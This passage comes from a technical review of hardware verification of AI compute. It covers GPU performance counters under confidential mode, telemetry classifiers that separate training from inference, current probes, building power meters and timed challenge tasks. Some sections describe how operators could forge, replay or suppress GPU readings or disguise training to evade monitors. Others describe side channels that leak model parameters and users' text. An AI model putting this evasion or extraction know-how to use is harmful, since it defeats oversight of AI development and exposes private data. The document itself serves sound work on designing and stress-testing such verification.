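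These figures suggest that the overhead of reading counters could be low enough for routine monitoring. At the test programs' average of 30 microseconds per kernel, Penrose would take about three samples a second, or nearly 290,000 a day from a busy GPU. This should be plenty to recognise a training run that lasts for weeks. However, Penrose reads only counters that don't require the GPU to repeat a kernel, so it collects less about each kernel than Wave does.

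#### Where the privacy protection ends

Penrose has to group histograms by application without learning the application's name. It computes a fingerprint from the order in which an application runs its kernels, and treats similar fingerprints as coming from the same application. This identified over 95% of test programs correctly. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of a public program and look for a match, so Penrose doesn't hide how popular public programs are. To make such matches harder, developers of private programs can add a secret value when they build the software.

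Encryption doesn't protect a user who is alone in a group. If only one company runs an application, for example, the total for that application is that company's profile, even with no name attached. McDougall and colleagues considered adding random noise, which would help such a user, but found that it degraded the detail chip designers need.

The protection also assumes that both servers follow the rules and don't work together. If they colluded, the aggregation server could pass individual histograms to the chip designer to decrypt. Tor would still make it hard to find out who sent them.

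A regulator couldn't use Penrose in its present form because the system is designed to break the link between a reading and its owner. The same addition method could instead combine readings from all of one operator's GPUs, so the regulator would see the operator's total but not which customer ran which job. That would protect customers better than handing over a separate record for each GPU, but it would make a single GPU doing forbidden work harder to spot.

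Operators under investigation would also have a reason to send false data, whereas Penrose assumes its volunteers are honest. McDougall and colleagues suggest that an H100 could sign its counter readings with the secret key it already uses for attestation. A regulator could then check that the readings came from a real GPU.

### Using counters on a confidential GPU

Wave and Penrose read the counters through Nsight Compute, and ShadowScope uses a related NVIDIA interface called CUPTI. Full confidential mode blocks both tools, even for the guest. Of the GPUs in the three studies, only the H100 has confidential mode, and Wave's tests on it must have run without full confidential mode.

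| Approach | Available now? | Who sees the counts | What a verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mode | Yes | The guest | The guest's software, on a GPU whose protections may be off |
| Counters readable only by the guest | No, NVIDIA would have to allow it | The guest | The guest's monitoring program and the GPU |
| Check inside the GPU | No, it needs new hardware | The GPU | The chipmaker, and whoever supplied the reference values |

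#### Developer mode as a rehearsal

Developer mode is unsuitable for customers' data, but it could be useful before a service goes live. Wave's counts depend on the dimensions of the weight tables and hardly at all on their values. A company could therefore profile a model of the same shape as its production model, using random weights and invented prompts, and expose only the architecture.

This would produce the expected counts for a later check. It wouldn't show what the GPU did afterwards in full confidential mode, because the verifier would have no counts from that mode to compare with the expected ones.

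#### Counters inside the guest

NVIDIA could let the guest read the counters while still blocking the host. Intel already allows this for a TDX guest's own CPU counters. A monitoring program in the guest could then run Wave's size check and send out only "yes" or "no".

But if a verifier trusts a program in the guest, that program can more simply open the model's files and count the weights directly, with no profiler and no slowdown. Counters would add evidence about what happens after loading. For example, they could reveal that a server loaded a large model but is answering customers with a small one.

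Separating the monitor from the server may be difficult. Almusaddar and colleagues note that CUPTI can profile only kernels that run in the same GPU context as the profiler, which usually means inside the same program. If the operator writes the server software, the verifier would want a monitor that the operator can't alter, and the current interface doesn't readily support that.

#### A verdict from the chip

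Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the operator controls the hardware that contains the counters. Relying on the counters requires attested monitoring firmware and a tamper-resistant way to read them, and they write that neither exists yet. A validator inside the GPU could supply part of this, because the detailed counts would never leave the chip and the guest's software could not edit them.

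ShadowScope+ would need changes before an outside verifier could rely on it. It sends its alarm through the GPU driver, which in confidential mode runs inside the guest, so a dishonest guest could suppress the alarm. The GPU would have to sign each verdict together with a nonce from the verifier, and the verifier would have to treat a missing verdict as a failure. Anyone who had stolen the GPU's signing key could still forge verdicts.

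The reference values raise a similar problem because the proposed design stores them in the GPU's ordinary memory, where the guest's software could replace them with values that match a forbidden program. To prevent this, an auditor could sign the approved values, and the validator could reject any others. But each software update that changed a kernel would then need new signed values, and AI companies often update their kernels to make them faster.

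A verifier who could keep changing the reference values could gradually recover the counts and eventually the model's dimensions, as with an adjustable pass mark in an enclave audit. Fixing the thresholds would prevent this without weakening a simple size check.

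## Nine basic GPU readings: telling training from other work

Confidential mode switches off the performance counters that Wave, ShadowScope and Penrose need, but software in the guest can still read coarser figures such as power draw. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether such figures are enough to distinguish AI training from other GPU work. A regulator could use such a test to enforce a rule that lets a company run models on certain machines but not train new ones there.

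Their classifier takes nine readings once a second from NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring library:

| Reading | What it shows |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of the time that the GPU is running a program |
| Memory utilization | Share of the time that it is reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | How much of its memory is occupied |
| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| Core clock, memory clock (two readings) | How fast the processing cores and the memory are running |
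| PCIe sent, PCIe received (two readings) | Data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server |

Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, which came out in 2016, provides these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job.

### Why training looks different

When a model answers a question, numbers pass through its layers in one direction, which is called the forward pass. Training adds a *backward pass*. The software compares the model's prediction with the correct answer, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights.

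The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other calculates how to change the layer's own weights. The example layer in the discussion of Wave needed about 33.6 million operations for a forward pass with a batch of four. Its backward pass would need about 67.1 million, for a total of 100.7 million. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation, and roughly three times as much energy, as running the model on it.

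Training doesn't necessarily draw more power than inference at any given moment, since an inference server can keep its GPU just as busy by processing three times as much text. Rahman and Tajdari also looked at the ratio of calculation to memory traffic, a common way to characterise GPU work, but 101 of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 had a ratio in the same range as training. The classifier therefore also uses changes over time, such as how steady the power is, whether it rises and falls regularly, and how quickly memory fills after a job starts.

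### The test and its results

The study covers 1,404 runs, which used about 117 GPU-hours. Training made up 867 of the runs, on models ranging from small image networks to language models with 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The runs used nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs.

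Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as averages, ranges and measures of rhythm. They gave these statistics to a *random forest* of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window using simple tests, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines the trees' results. They tested the forest only on runs it had not trained on, because having near-identical windows from the same run in both training and testing could have inflated the score.

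| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Windows that the classifier labelled correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Training windows that it recognised |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Windows of other work that it labelled as training |

Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. A simpler method that adds up the evidence from each reading separately reached only 89.8%, so combinations of readings evidently matter.

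When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was still at least 99.4% accurate. But classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data center GPUs, so a regulator would need recordings from a range of hardware. The classifier detected disguised training less reliably, with detection rates from 43% to 100% for disguises missing from its training data.

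These tests were much smaller than the training runs regulators care about most, which use thousands of GPUs across many machines. They also did not include inference servers handling many users at once, such as those that run commercial chatbots. The false-positive rate in a real data center could therefore be quite different.

### How 3% becomes 306 false alarms

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 GPUs, all doing permitted work. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, one round of 30-second windows would produce:

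10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 false alarms

A day contains 2,880 such rounds, so the regulator would receive about 880,000 false alarms a day if it treated each window separately.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms if the classifier's mistakes are random. If each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003%. Among 10,000 GPUs, that would be about 0.3 false alarms for each set of three windows. The classifier would still recognise about 96.7% of training in all three windows (0.989³). It would miss training that stopped before the third window, but a large training run lasts for weeks.

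Repeating the measurement does not help if the mistakes come from particular jobs. Some permitted job might resemble training for as long as it runs, and if 306 GPUs are running it, the same 306 will raise an alarm in every window. Checking neighbouring GPUs has the same weakness, because a company may run one inference service on thousands of them.

Real mistakes probably fall between these extremes. Rahman and Tajdari don't report whether their false alarms came from a few runs or were spread across many, so the benefit of waiting is hard to estimate. In their data, a new window starts every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings and are not independent. Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor over successive windows in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, and it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Even that rate would mean over 1,100 alarms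 an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

If a job keeps causing false alarms, an inspector could examine it once and add recordings of it to the classifier's training data. Because the classifier gives a probability, the regulator could also raise the threshold for an alarm. That would reduce false alarms, but more training jobs would go undetected. A cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers would probably choose a higher threshold than a regulator looking for a secret project.

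Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden training is rare. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were secretly training, one round would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 others, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. In the study's tests, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but more than half of the windows came from training. An alarm is therefore a reasonable basis for asking questions but a poor one for automatically shutting down a machine.

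### Three conditions for trusting the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that someone can fake NVML readings or replay old ones. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that NVML's power figures rose and fell closely with those from a smart plug at the wall during ordinary work. This shows that the sensor is reasonably accurate, but an operator could still report false figures.

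They therefore set three conditions for using the classifier against an operator who controls the machine. Confidential mode provides part of each.

| Condition | What confidential mode provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A protected path from the GPU's sensors to the monitoring program | Firmware signed by NVIDIA, and an encrypted link between the GPU and the guest | Protection against the guest's own software |
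| Signed and fresh telemetry | A signing key in the GPU, which it uses for attestation reports | The GPU's signature on the readings themselves |
| Attested monitoring software | CPU attestation of the software that the guest loaded at launch | A monitor that the regulator has approved, and evidence that it is still running unaltered |

The encrypted link stops the host from changing a reading, but whoever controls the guest could replace NVIDIA's driver with one that reports false values. A verifier can rule this out by accepting only guests whose attestation shows an approved driver. To do so, the verifier needs some control over what the guest runs. A regulator might obtain that by law, but a cloud company may not have it over its customers.

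According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the attestation report that the GPU signs covers its identity, firmware and security settings, but not its power or utilization. A monitoring program in the guest could sign those readings with its own key and include a nonce from the regulator to prove that they are recent. This would show which program sent the readings, but not that they came from the GPU. NVIDIA could fix this by having the GPU's firmware sign them.

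The third condition covers both the classifier and the program that collects the readings. Otherwise, an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. CPU attestation can detect such a substitution only at launch. The monitor also needs protection from other programs in the same guest, especially if the operator has administrator rights there.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about existing hardware in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They write that even the H100 has no trustworthy way to record its own use, and that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. They credit confidential mode with "basic telemetry sealing" but not with reliable accounting of what the GPU has done.

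Confidential mode can also make monitoring harder. In Rahman and Tajdari's other scenario, a cloud company checks its customers. On many ordinary servers, the company can collect the readings without the customer's help. In confidential mode, it has to get them from the guest, and so from the customer it is trying to check.

### No runs in confidential mode

Rahman and Tajdari report no runs in confidential mode. Four of their nine GPU models could have used it: the two versions of the H100, the H200 and the B200. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes do not list the other five, two versions of the older A100 and three consumer cards, as supporting it.

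The 98.2% accuracy may not carry over to confidential mode, which can change a GPU's utilization and power draw, as Asad and Grunseid found. A classifier trained on ordinary runs might mislabel a job because of these changes.

One version of the classifier works in two stages, first separating AI from other work and then training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses only patterns over time, so a uniform drop in power should matter less. Delays from encryption might still alter the patterns.

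Testing the classifier inside a confidential guest should be fairly easy. Researchers could repeat some of the runs there and retrain the classifier on the results, but they would first have to confirm that all nine readings are available. Asad and Grunseid obtained three of them (GPU utilization, power and memory use), so six still need to be checked.

### What the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the readings contain no prompts, weights or training data. This is true of each reading, but a long series of them can reveal a good deal about a company's business.

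Memory use is a clue to a model's size. If it jumps by 16 gigabytes when a server starts, and each parameter takes up two bytes, the model probably has about 8 billion parameters. A server that reserves most of the GPU's memory in advance would hide the model's size. Utilization and power show how busy a service is at each hour, so a competitor might use them to estimate demand. Bursts of PCIe traffic can show when a company saves copies of a model during training. Over several months, the readings could show when the company started and stopped training a new model.

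Researchers have extracted more than this from power and temperature. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and details of its size and structure with 100% accuracy. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a GPU's power draw to estimate the ages of invented users with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

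That is a small improvement under controlled conditions, and Fu and colleagues took readings dozens of times a second. Readings taken once a second would probably reveal much less about any user. But the result undermines the idea that power readings are safe simply because they contain no text. Rahman and Tajdari suggest testing other sampling rates to see whether more frequent readings improve the classifier, but such readings would also give a snoop more information.

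NVIDIA responded to Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry should be disabled for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. If NVIDIA enforced this inside the guest, the classifier would have no data. A compromise would be to keep the readings available inside the guest, run the classifier there, and export only its results. Nine readings a second produce 777,600 numbers a day, while classifying each 30-second window produces 2,880 yes-or-no results, which could be reduced to a single daily one. Where training is forbidden, an honest operator's results would almost always be "no", so a competitor would learn very little from them. With this arrangement, the regulator would depend entirely on the software in the guest, which makes the third condition even more important.

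### Other proposed hardware mechanisms

Workload classification is one of several ways AI chips might provide evidence about how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups of proposals from an August 2024 workshop.

| Proposal | How it would work | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
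| Verifiable training and inference | The chip signs a statement of how much computing it did, or what kind | Counters, attestation and enclaves | Meters that the owner can't reset |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Chips connect only to approved chips, or only up to a set number | Encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs | A secure way to check a whole cluster and replace broken chips |
| Location verification | The chip answers signed messages from servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Methods for locating devices on the internet | Keys that the owner can't copy to another chip, and better accuracy near borders |
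| Offline licensing | The chip does only as much work as a signed licence allows | Secure startup, and paid licences that unlock features on some Intel processors | Meters and memory that resist tampering |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier belongs in the first group. It is more practical than most of the other proposals because GPUs in use today already provide the readings. O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, while the number of chips without them keeps growing. They therefore favour methods that can work on existing chips, for example through new firmware.

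The missing component for workload verification is called a *secure meter*. It would count things like arithmetic operations or memory traffic, as a performance counter does, but the user couldn't reset it. It would also have to keep its total when the power goes off. Permanent memory is too slow to update after every operation, so the chip might save the total once an hour and use a small reserve of electricity to save it again if the power fails.

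A secure meter also needs physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that existing enclaves were not designed for an untrusted operator with unsupervised physical access to the machine, and the TEE.fail attack has since shown how serious that weakness is. One proposal is a sealed enclosure that erases the chip's keys if anyone opens it. The enclosure would have to let out the heat of a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and it would make the machine harder to repair. False alarms are also a problem, because in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a rare fault in the tamper sensors could repeatedly interrupt training.

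Winning public acceptance may be as hard as the engineering. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a built-in way to listen to encrypted phone calls. Privacy objections and flaws in the technology kept it from wide use. To avoid a repeat, O'Gara and colleagues suggest monitoring only the most powerful AI chips and publishing how the mechanisms work. Chips could also reject any change to the monitoring rules unless several countries had approved it.

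## Current probes and timed tasks: measuring a GPU from outside

An operator who controls a server's software can falsify the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. A verifier can instead measure signals that don't depend on the GPU's own reports, such as the current in its power cable or the time the GPU takes to complete a task. Confidential mode hides neither, so these measurements could still work on a GPU inside an enclave. But they can also reveal information about the model and its users.

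### A probe around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times under each of three training methods. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

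Thirty statistics summarized each recording, most of them describing how much of the signal lies at each frequency. A random forest used these statistics to classify the work as AI training, AI inference, or not AI. On models absent from its training data, it chose the right class 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The test used only one GPU, and its inference runs processed prompts without generating answers, so it left out much of what a chatbot server does. Every training recording also contained at least one full training step. A large model can take longer than five seconds to complete a step, so a verifier might need longer recordings.

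#### Why the optimizer update stands out

Each training step ends with the *optimizer update*, which changes the model's weights. The forward and backward passes before it consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. The update needs only a few operations per weight, but it must read and rewrite every weight in memory.

Many training methods also keep two running averages for each weight. To update a weight, the GPU reads four numbers (the weight, its correction and the two averages) and writes back three. At four bytes per number, that is 28 bytes per weight, or 224 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. At the H200's advertised memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second, the update takes at least 47 milliseconds.

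When training updates the weights, the arithmetic units spend most of the time waiting for memory, so the current dips and becomes steadier. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it has no such dip. Gargiulo and Kulp found the clearest differences between the phases at frequencies under 200 hertz, far below the highest frequency their probe could record.

### Checking a declared workload

A classifier of this kind has to learn to recognize training. In November 2026, Kimpson tested a different approach, in which the operator declares what a GPU does and the verifier checks for any other activity. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and idling, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor learned only from recordings of that work, without any examples of training.

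The monitor scored the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside the declared inference in stretches of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 stretches he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

Its false-alarm rate is less certain. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but this is weak evidence about busy servers because the GPU was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. Kimpson's upper estimate for text generation is about six false alarms an hour.

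An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, not that it was AI. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

The method depends on the original recordings. If they leave out a declared workload, the verifier will usually notice, because the monitor raises alarms whenever that workload runs. In one test without idle recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. If the recordings include training, the monitor may not raise an alarm when training runs, so a lack of alarms isn't evidence that it works. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training they run themselves.

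The recordings also need to cover several days. When Kimpson used a short sample from one day, the monitor flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. A company that serves many models and often updates its software would need a much larger set of recordings, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

The main advantage is that the monitor learns on the same GPU it later checks. When Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his recordings of prompt processing, one labelled 2.4% of the recordings as training and the other labelled 100%.

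### From one GPU to a whole building

Fitting a probe to every GPU in a large data center would be expensive and intrusive. A meter on the building's power supply would cover them all but provide much less information. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this approach with simulated power readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

A building meter might take ten readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. Power supplies and other equipment smooth out quick changes before they reach the meter. The meter also measures the combined power of every job in the building, so the verifier can't tell which GPU is doing what. The brief dip during the optimizer update is therefore no longer a practical signal at the building meter.

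The rhythm of large-scale training remains visible in the power draw. When many GPUs train one model, they compute at the same time and then pause about once a second to exchange results. In the simulation, power fell by about 30% during each pause. A change that 10,000 GPUs make together is 10,000 times as large as one GPU's change, while random, independent changes add up to only about 100 times one GPU's change. The rhythm may therefore be easier to detect across a large cluster than on a single card. On one A100, it changed the power by only about 0.4%.

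The rhythm drifts because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. Kimpson and colleagues tracked this drift with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a tone as its pitch changes. With five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that no one had tried to hide, and raised false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If each reading averaged a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle would cancel out.

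A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would mean about three false alarms per building per day. Combining the evidence over the whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

#### Other loads with the same rhythm

Those rates apply to the kind of inference in the simulation, but other workloads can look much more like training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three detection rules on five workloads that did not train a model. Each rule classified every workload as training in at least 97% of recordings.

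One load was a non-AI program that repeated the same cycle, another was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts, and a third was a power controller switching between two levels. The other two did some or all of the calculations of training without updating a model. A building meter records only the pattern of power use, so better software can't distinguish two activities that produce the same pattern.

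A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each building, but would need access to the building's equipment to compile it. Batteries that smooth a data center's demand on the grid could also flatten the training rhythm before it reached the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the GPUs.

The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. Published measurements support its model of training, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real power readings.

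#### How much computing, not just what kind

Power is a poor measure of how much computing a GPU has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied by a factor of about 25 across the settings they measured. The difference came mainly from the number format and partly from the values being processed. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the GPU's whole declared capacity.

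The verifier can narrow this range by running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. That helps only if the verifier knows the monitored GPU's clock speed, which a power meter does not record. A regulator enforcing a limit on total computing would therefore need other evidence.

Across the power studies, deliberate disguise made training harder to detect in some cases, usually at a cost in training speed or efficiency.

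### Sending tasks and timing the answers

A verifier can also test a GPU without installing a meter. Monfared and colleagues used four types of task to study a method in which the verifier sends the GPU a task and checks both the answer and how long it took. If another job is using the same part of the GPU, the answer arrives late. Each task includes a nonce, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance.

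| Task | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Try many inputs until one produces a sufficiently small hash | Other use of the GPU's general-purpose cores and memory |
| Chain of squarings | Square a large number again and again, where each step needs the previous result | Other use of the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large tables of numbers, repeating until a result meets a target | Other use of the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI |
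| Memory check | Compute a hash from random data that should already be in GPU memory | Moving that data out of GPU memory |

The search puzzle depends on luck, so its solving time varies a lot and the verifier has to average many attempts. The chain of squarings is more predictable. Starting from a number *g*, the GPU computes

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

by squaring *T* times. Extra cores can run more chains at once but can't make one chain finish sooner. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check *y* without repeating all the steps.

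The verifier can check a matrix multiplication cheaply too. Suppose the GPU reports that *A* × *B* = *C*. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers takes far less work than multiplying two matrices. With exact arithmetic, a wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most 1 time in 32. For the 32,768 by 32,768 matrices in the H100 tests, five checks need about 2,000 times fewer operations than the full multiplication. GPU arithmetic involves rounding, so the verifier has to allow for small differences.

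#### Four assumptions about trust

Monfared and colleagues consider four situations, which differ in what the verifier can trust.

| Setting | What the verifier can rely on | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither host nor GPU is trusted | Its own clock and its checks on the answers | Everything the machine reports about itself |
| An enclave on the host, with an untrusted GPU | The software that issues tasks and records answers | Whether the GPU behaved correctly |
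| Confidential mode on CPU and GPU | A protected channel and some protection for telemetry | How much work the GPU has done |
| A trusted host with an untrusted GPU | Tasks and timings from the host | What else the GPU is running |

The tasks were designed mainly for the first setting. In confidential mode, the timings could add evidence that the attestation report leaves out. The host can't submit work to a confidential GPU directly, so a program in the guest would have to relay each task. Encryption would also add a delay, so the verifier would need to measure normal response times again in that mode.

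#### What the timings showed

On a T4, an older and smaller data center GPU, the search puzzle took longer when a language model ran alongside it, and larger models delayed it more. The chain of squarings also slowed down. On an H100, larger language models slowed the matrix task more because the models and the task both needed the tensor cores.

The memory check gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and asked for a hash of it at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. When they moved the data to the host's memory, returning the hash took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit beside the data, so some of the data moved out of GPU memory, which caused a detectable delay.

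The other three tasks ran continuously during the overhead tests, where they noticeably raised the GPU's power draw and reduced the number of tokens a language model could produce. The memory check used little extra power and hardly slowed the model.

However, the memory check takes up most of the GPU's memory. On the common 80-gigabyte H100, it would leave about 20 gigabytes, just enough for the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes each. This might suit a regulator who wants a GPU to remain unused or run only small models, but it would be a poor way to monitor a company permitted to run large ones.

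A late answer shows that something else was using the GPU, but not whether that work was training. The answers may also come from another GPU of the same model, because the hardware fingerprint proposed by Monfared and colleagues identifies the model, not the individual chip. They set no formal thresholds and report no error rates, so their results can't be compared directly with the current probe's 97% accuracy.

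### What the same signals can expose

Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that response times may reveal patterns in a customer's workload. Power and magnetic signals can reveal much more. In 2022, Maia and colleagues recovered a neural network's architecture from the magnetic field around a GPU's power supply, which is roughly where a verifier's current probe would sit. Gargiulo and Kulp cite this result, as do Kimpson and colleagues.

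Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, went further and extracted a model's parameters from a GPU's tensor cores. They predicted how much energy the chip would use for different possible parameter values and looked for the prediction that best matched the measured signal. This required a probe very close to the GPU, but in an exploratory test they detected the GPU's radiation from 100 centimetres away, through glass. A sensor therefore need not touch the GPU to pick up useful signals, though this result doesn't mean someone could copy a large model from that distance.

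#### Text from a model's choice of experts

Some language models contain many smaller networks called *experts* and send each token to only a few of them. This *mixture-of-experts* design reduces computation, but the choice of experts depends on the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tests whether a record of those choices is enough to reconstruct the text.

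They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each of its 24 layers has 32 experts and chooses four of them for each token. Four experts out of 32 can form 35,960 different groups, so one layer's choice can carry at most

log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits

All 24 layers together could carry up to 363 bits per token. Some experts are chosen more often than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits, and overlap between the choices in different layers lowers it further. But identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits, so the record could easily contain enough information.

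Nuriyev and Kulp recorded the choices for 100 million tokens of web text and trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from them. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that considered each token separately recovered 63.1%. Random errors in the record reduced the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction.

The decoder had a complete and accurate record from all 24 layers and learned from the same model it later attacked. Nuriyev and Kulp did not obtain the record from power, magnetic fields or any other physical signal. They cite a study that inferred the choices from performance counters, which full confidential mode switches off.

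It is therefore not yet known whether a verifier's power probe could collect such a record. Collecting one may be easier when a service places different experts on different GPUs, because the attacker might only need to know which GPU was active at each moment, and a probe on each GPU would record that. A busy server handles tokens from many users at once, which should make any one person's text much harder to separate. Even so, it would be unwise to treat detailed readings from such a service as harmless machine data.

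### Sampling rate, ownership and output

Recognising training doesn't require the fastest probe. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%. The slower readings would leave out much of the fine detail a thief could use, although nobody has shown that they are safe.

The limit should be built into the hardware, for example as a filter that removes fast signals before the meter records them. If only software set the limit, whoever controlled the software could raise it later. A building meter that takes two readings a second would protect individual customers even better, but it would provide less evidence about what any particular GPU was doing.

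The verifier needs to control the meter, but the operator would then be letting an outsider install a device that could help copy its models. To address this, both sides could inspect a batch of identical meters, choose some at random to install and take others apart. The installed meters would need seals and regular checks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need people on site continuously, which would be expensive.

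The last decision is whether the raw readings leave the building. At two bytes per reading, a probe taking 10 million readings a second produces about 1.7 terabytes a day for each GPU, and one taking 38,000 readings a second produces about 6.6 gigabytes. Sending all of that to a regulator would be costly and create a large store of sensitive data.

As with the telemetry classifier, a small computer next to the meter could analyze the readings and send out only the result, once the regulator and operator had both examined its software. This would leave the regulator little evidence for investigating an alarm, so the meter could keep recent readings in sealed storage on site. The regulator and operator would open the storage together after an alarm and otherwise erase the readings after a fixed period.
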